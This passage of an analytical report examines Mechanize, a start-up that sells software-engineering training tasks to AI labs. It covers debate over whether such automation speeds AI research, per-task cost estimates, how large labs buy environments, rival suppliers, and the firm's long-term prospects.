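Miceli's evidence comes from what she observed in her research, and Perrigo gives no headcount, but the evidence is still a good reason to reject the title. It doesn't contradict the founders' narrower claim that cheap labelling can't teach a model to run a large software project. Labs can pay specialists for that and still employ many low-paid workers for everything else.

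### The worry about faster AI research

AI developers write software too, so a tool that automates software engineering could also speed up AI development. The day after the May essay appeared, Chris Leong called the choice of software engineering "even more irresponsible" than the company's original plan in *Chris Leong's Quick takes*, his thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. He didn't explain the mechanism, but Matthew Barnett, replying the same day, identified it as a "software singularity", a runaway process in which AI improves the software behind AI and each improved AI does this faster.

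Barnett thought such a runaway unlikely. Without one, he argued, automating software work is valuable mainly because it accounts for a large and growing share of white-collar wages, which is also a business reason to start there. He said he would expect faster AI development to do more good than harm even if a runaway were likely, because people alive today would get medical and economic benefits sooner. Leong asked whether the runaway was "unlikely enough that you're willing to bet the house on it" and suggested waiting to see whether progress stalled before trying to speed it up.

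Google DeepMind, where Besiroglu now works, has since given two different accounts of AI's effect on its own research. In October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, it reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. But in an interview reported by The News International in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

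Both accounts could be true. If progress would otherwise have slowed, AI could be responsible for much of the recent gain while the overall pace stayed the same. The October figures support Barnett's view so far, because they come from a lab where AI writes most of the code and runaway progress has not followed. They are weaker evidence about a lab where AI works without people steering it, which is what Mechanize wants to make possible.

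## What tasks cost and how Mechanize competes

Mechanize doesn't publish its prices, but in August 2025 its founders explained why they thought labs should pay a lot for each task. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil and colleagues say a lab with a fixed budget can either pay engineers to build a few tasks by hand or use software to generate many more, which will on average be less varied and give a weaker training signal. The founders predicted that within about a year labs would prefer quality and spend "a few thousand dollars per task" to train their flagship models.

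### The $2,400 calculation

The founders started with the computing power that a lab uses on each task. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word, and xAI charged $15 per million tokens of output from its Grok 4 model. The founders assumed that an attempt would soon take about 500,000 tokens and that a lab would make 64 attempts at each task:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480

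Labs usually reuse a task in several training runs, some for research and some for the models they release. Using a task five times brings the total cost to $2,400.

The 500,000-token figure was a forecast. In the founders' experience, attempts at the hardest tasks in August 2025 averaged around 100,000 tokens, and Epoch AI had found that the length of such transcripts was growing about fivefold a year. At 100,000 tokens, one run costs $96 and five runs cost $480, which is why the essay gives about $500 per task as the sensible minimum price at the time. Spending also scales with the number of attempts, so a lab that made 16 attempts instead of 64 would spend a quarter as much.

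### Does costly computing justify costly tasks?

The founders argue that data and computing power complement each other, so a lab that spends too little on one wastes much of what it spends on the other. They compare using $2,400 of computing power on a $100 task to putting cheap tyres on a Ferrari.

Arithmetic supports part of this. The $100 task costs the lab $2,500 in total. A $500 task would raise the total by 16 percent, to $2,900, so it is the better purchase if the model learns more than 16 percent more from it. The argument is weaker for very expensive tasks. Raising the task's price from $2,500 to $5,000 increases the total by 51 percent, from $4,900 to $7,400, so the model would have to learn more than 51 percent more from the $5,000 task.

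The right price therefore depends on how much extra money improves a task, which the founders don't estimate. A simple model, which is not Mechanize's own, shows how much this matters. Suppose the value of a task grows in proportion to p^a, where p is its price and a is a number between 0 and 1. If each task uses computing power costing c, and the lab can buy as many tasks as its budget allows, it gets the most value by paying:

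p = c × a ÷ (1 − a)

| Extra value from doubling the price | a | Best price when c is $2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.1 | $267 |
| 15% | 0.2 | $600 |
| 41% | 0.5 | $2,400 |

In this model, the best price for a task rises in proportion to the cost of computing, as the founders predicted. But it reaches thousands of dollars only if doubling the price makes the task about 40 percent more valuable.

The $2,400 figure may be too high. The founders use xAI's retail price because a lab that trains on its chips gives up the chance to sell their output. But if some chips would otherwise stand idle, or if the lab would have to cut its price to sell more, training costs less than the retail price implies. The calculation also applies the output price to the whole transcript, although much of it consists of files and test results that the agent only reads, and AI companies usually charge less for text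 a model reads than for text it writes. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the cost of updating the model after the attempts.

Two weeks after the essay appeared, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research gave a lower estimate in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He estimated that a long attempt costs $0.10 to $1 and assumed 100 to 1,000 attempts, for a total of $10 to $1,000 per task. He also thought a lab could reasonably spend roughly as much on the environment.

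The commenter jsd then linked to the Mechanize essay, which Greenblatt hadn't seen. Greenblatt agreed with its direction but thought its estimate of what labs would spend on the average environment within a year was too high by "maybe 10x or more". jsd noticed that the two estimates assumed similar numbers of attempts, since 64 attempts in each of five runs make 320. But Mechanize put the cost of an attempt at $7.50, while Greenblatt put it at $1 at most, even though hard software tasks often used millions of tokens.

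Greenblatt replied that labs also train on many smaller tasks, and that retail prices could easily be three times what companies pay for computing. The price correction alone would reduce the $2,400 to $800. He also expected labs to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on computing for RL, because they can scale up chip purchases faster than purchases of good environments. A tenth of $800 is $80 per task. However, he was describing the typical environment, and he found it more plausible that labs would pay thousands of dollars for some very good ones. Mechanize aims to sell that kind, so it could do well even if he is right about the average.

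### What labs pay

The best public evidence on prices comes from interviews that Barber and Denain published in early 2026. Several interviewees gave a range of $200 to $2,000 per task. One founder called $20,000 "rare but possible", and that price comes up for especially complex software engineering tasks. About five months after the forecast, the usual price was still below a few thousand dollars, though the top of the range was close. The forecast had until about August 2026 to come true, so the interviews can't show whether it was right. Barber and Denain also mention the $2,400 computing cost, but their source is Mechanize, so this isn't independent evidence.

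Spending on environments has grown quickly since late 2025. The Information reported in April 2026 that annualised revenue at Fleet, which sells copies of popular applications, had grown from $1 million in late 2025 to more than $60 million. Its source was one person with knowledge of Fleet's fundraising. Fleet calculates this figure by multiplying its latest quarter's revenue by four, so $60 million means $15 million in one quarter. The growth could come from higher prices, more sales or both.

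A task's price depends partly on whether other tasks can share its environment. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the price of a simple website copy at about $20,000. If a lab uses the copy for 200 tasks, that adds $100 to the cost of each task. A convincing copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000, according to one of Barber and Denain's interviewees. Coding environments more often contain a single task, so the cost of that task includes the whole cost of its environment.

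Contracts are often worth six or seven figures per quarter. A researcher at one of the newer AI labs told Barber and Denain of contracts worth $300,000 to $500,000. A $400,000 contract would buy 200 tasks at $2,000 each, or 20 at $20,000 each.

Exclusive deals cost about four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones, according to two founders who gave this figure independently. A supplier that sells a task exclusively can't sell it to other labs, so the premium makes sense if the supplier could otherwise have sold it to four or five buyers. The exclusive buyer also keeps its rivals from training on the task.

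### A week of an engineer's time

Mechanize advertises $300,000 to $400,000 a year for software engineers, plus equity and a bonus. Its junior role pays $300,000 and requires no machine learning experience, according to Simplify's *Junior Software Engineer* listing.

These salaries allow a rough estimate of what a task costs to make, a figure Mechanize has not published. An engineer who works 50 weeks a year costs $6,000 to $8,000 a week in salary, and a typical task takes about a week. At $2,000 per task, Mechanize would have to sell each one to three or four labs just to cover that salary. Barber and Denain don't specify whether $2,000 is a non-exclusive price, but if it is, an exclusive sale would bring in $8,000 to $10,000.

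That would leave little for bonuses, reviewers, other staff and trial runs. At the essay's figure of $7.50 per attempt, 200 trial attempts would add $1,500. Mechanize therefore probably charges more than the usual range or sells many of its tasks to more than one lab. It could be selling at a loss, but the $9.1 million it raised in April 2026 would have paid 35 people an average of $300,000 a year for only about ten months. Unless its earlier investors put in much more, customers must have covered a large part of the payroll.

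Even at high prices, Mechanize would be fairly small. If 25 engineers each finished 50 tasks a year and the company sold each task for $20,000, it would take in $25 million a year, less than half of Fleet's reported annual rate. To grow much beyond that, it would need more engineers, faster production or repeat sales of the same tasks.

### How the largest labs buy

Anthropic, which had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, is often new suppliers' first customer. Kourabi and Patel believe that it works with more than a dozen suppliers and wants many competing suppliers so that environments become interchangeable and cheaper. It also gives some of them exclusive contracts and advice on building environments. To manage so many, it probably requires most of them to use particular technical frameworks, which would also make suppliers easier to replace.

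OpenAI buys from fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall, according to the same analysis, and it is building its own team so that it can rely less on suppliers. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams decide what to buy, and they have mainly wanted coding and computer-use environments. A company like Mechanize would therefore have to convince several teams there instead of one purchasing department.

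These habits put pressure on prices, especially for products that many firms can make. A supplier is in a stronger position if its tasks expose weaknesses that other suppliers' tasks miss, as Mechanize's are meant to.

### The other sellers

By January 2026, more than 35 start-ups had been founded to sell environments. Most had fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers, so Mechanize, with about 35 staff before the Google deal, was larger than most. Kourabi and Patel list Mechanize as a software engineering specialist, alongside general environment builders such as Fleet, Habitat and Bespoke Labs. Idler is a more direct rival. In a job advert on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, Idler describes environments that teach models to code and its plans to expand into other products.

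Fleet and similar firms sell applications that can support hundreds of tasks. The Information describes labs teaching models to use Salesforce's customer records, Zendesk's support software and Cerner's health records. Barber and Denain's interviewees also expected such office work to grow quickly. Mechanize is missing some of that growth by staying with software engineering, but that is where Kourabi and Patel found the strongest demand.

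Mercor, Surge and Turing have a different advantage, the ability to find large numbers of experts quickly. Their contractors include doctors, lawyers and finance professionals who write tasks and grading criteria for their own fields. Kourabi and Patel estimate Surge's annual revenue at close to $1 billion. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor describes itself as the leading labs' main supplier of data for AI agents, and it also sells to companies that build products on AI models, such as Cognition.

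Mercor bought the environment builder Deeptune in July 2026, which gave it simulated workplaces to go with its experts. Earlier that year, Fortune (2026) quoted Marco Mascorro of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz praising Deeptune's platform for training and testing models. Mascorro has reportedly invested in Mechanize too. A combined firm like Mercor can staff a large order much faster than Mechanize, which relies on the experience that full-time specialists gain over months.

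Open platforms could reduce what any supplier can charge for the technical setup. Prime Intellect runs a public hub where developers share environments. OpenEnv, an open-source project, provides a common interface that lets one developer's environment run on another's system.

The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) also shows how easily a developer can make a task harder. In Turing's simulated calendar, agents succeeded about 90 percent of the time when the task gave exact calendar identifiers, but only about 40 percent when it described the calendars in ordinary language. Customers who can make tasks harder this easily will pay extra only for hard tasks that take skill to design and grade.

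### How long the business can last

Labs don't need to keep paying for skills their models have mastered. They buy a copy of a website once and reuse it for later models, and they may drop tasks that have become too easy. Mechanize must therefore keep replacing its tasks with harder ones. Its founders expect no shortage of harder tasks and suggest future ones such as fixing large distributed systems under heavy load or running a mock online shop. Mechanize expects some tasks to become complex enough to need teams of engineers.

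Paying five engineers to work on such a task for four weeks would cost $120,000 at the lower advertised salary, six times the price that Barber and Denain's interviewees called rare. By the founders' reasoning, labs would pay this once they spent a similar amount on computing for each task. If token prices stayed constant, computing spending that started at $2,400 per task and grew fivefold a year would pass $120,000 in about two and a half years. Cheaper tokens would delay this.

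Automation threatens the simpler part of the market first. SWE-rebench, a benchmark that Kourabi and Patel use as an example, starts with about 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub. Software filters them, a language model writes the installation instructions, and the system keeps a task only if at least one test fails before the change and all the failing tests pass afterwards. This leaves 21,336 tasks. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub. If 25 Mechanize engineers together made 1,250 tasks a year, they would need almost 20 years to make as many.

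The automated tasks take their tests from public projects, so they can have the same faults that OpenAI found in public benchmarks. Mechanize can still charge for careful grading, but researchers are automating other parts of the work. *EnvHarness* (Lee, 2026) describes a system that uses a model's attempts to identify its weaknesses, then changes an existing environment to target them. Across five benchmarks, training on the changed environments beat training on the originals, with gains of up to 9 points on tasks the model hadn't practised.

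Mechanize's engineers do much the same. However, EnvHarness keeps the original environment's grader, and the engineers spend most of their time on graders. Mechanize also uses AI to automate some of its work, so better tools will lower its costs as well as its competitors'. Greenblatt guessed in September 2025 that models might be able to build good environments mostly on their own in about three years. He expected them to help people build environments well before that, so the effect on suppliers may be gradual.

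Labs can also do more of the work themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently. A lab that makes its own tasks avoids the supplier's profit margin, keeps its training priorities secret, and can test tasks on its own unreleased models. But it has to find and manage people who can make good tasks, and interviewees said maintaining quality at scale was the main difficulty. An outside supplier remains useful to a lab that can't build such a team quickly.

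Google has partly solved that problem by hiring much of Mechanize's team. This may also make other labs more cautious about buying from Mechanize. When Meta absorbed most of Scale AI, a large data supplier, several labs mostly stopped buying from Scale because they didn't want Meta to learn what data they needed most. Mechanize is in a better position than Scale was because it would remain a separate company and still own its technology, under the terms reported in August in ifeng's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026). But the engineers who left may know what Google's competitors asked Mechanize to build.
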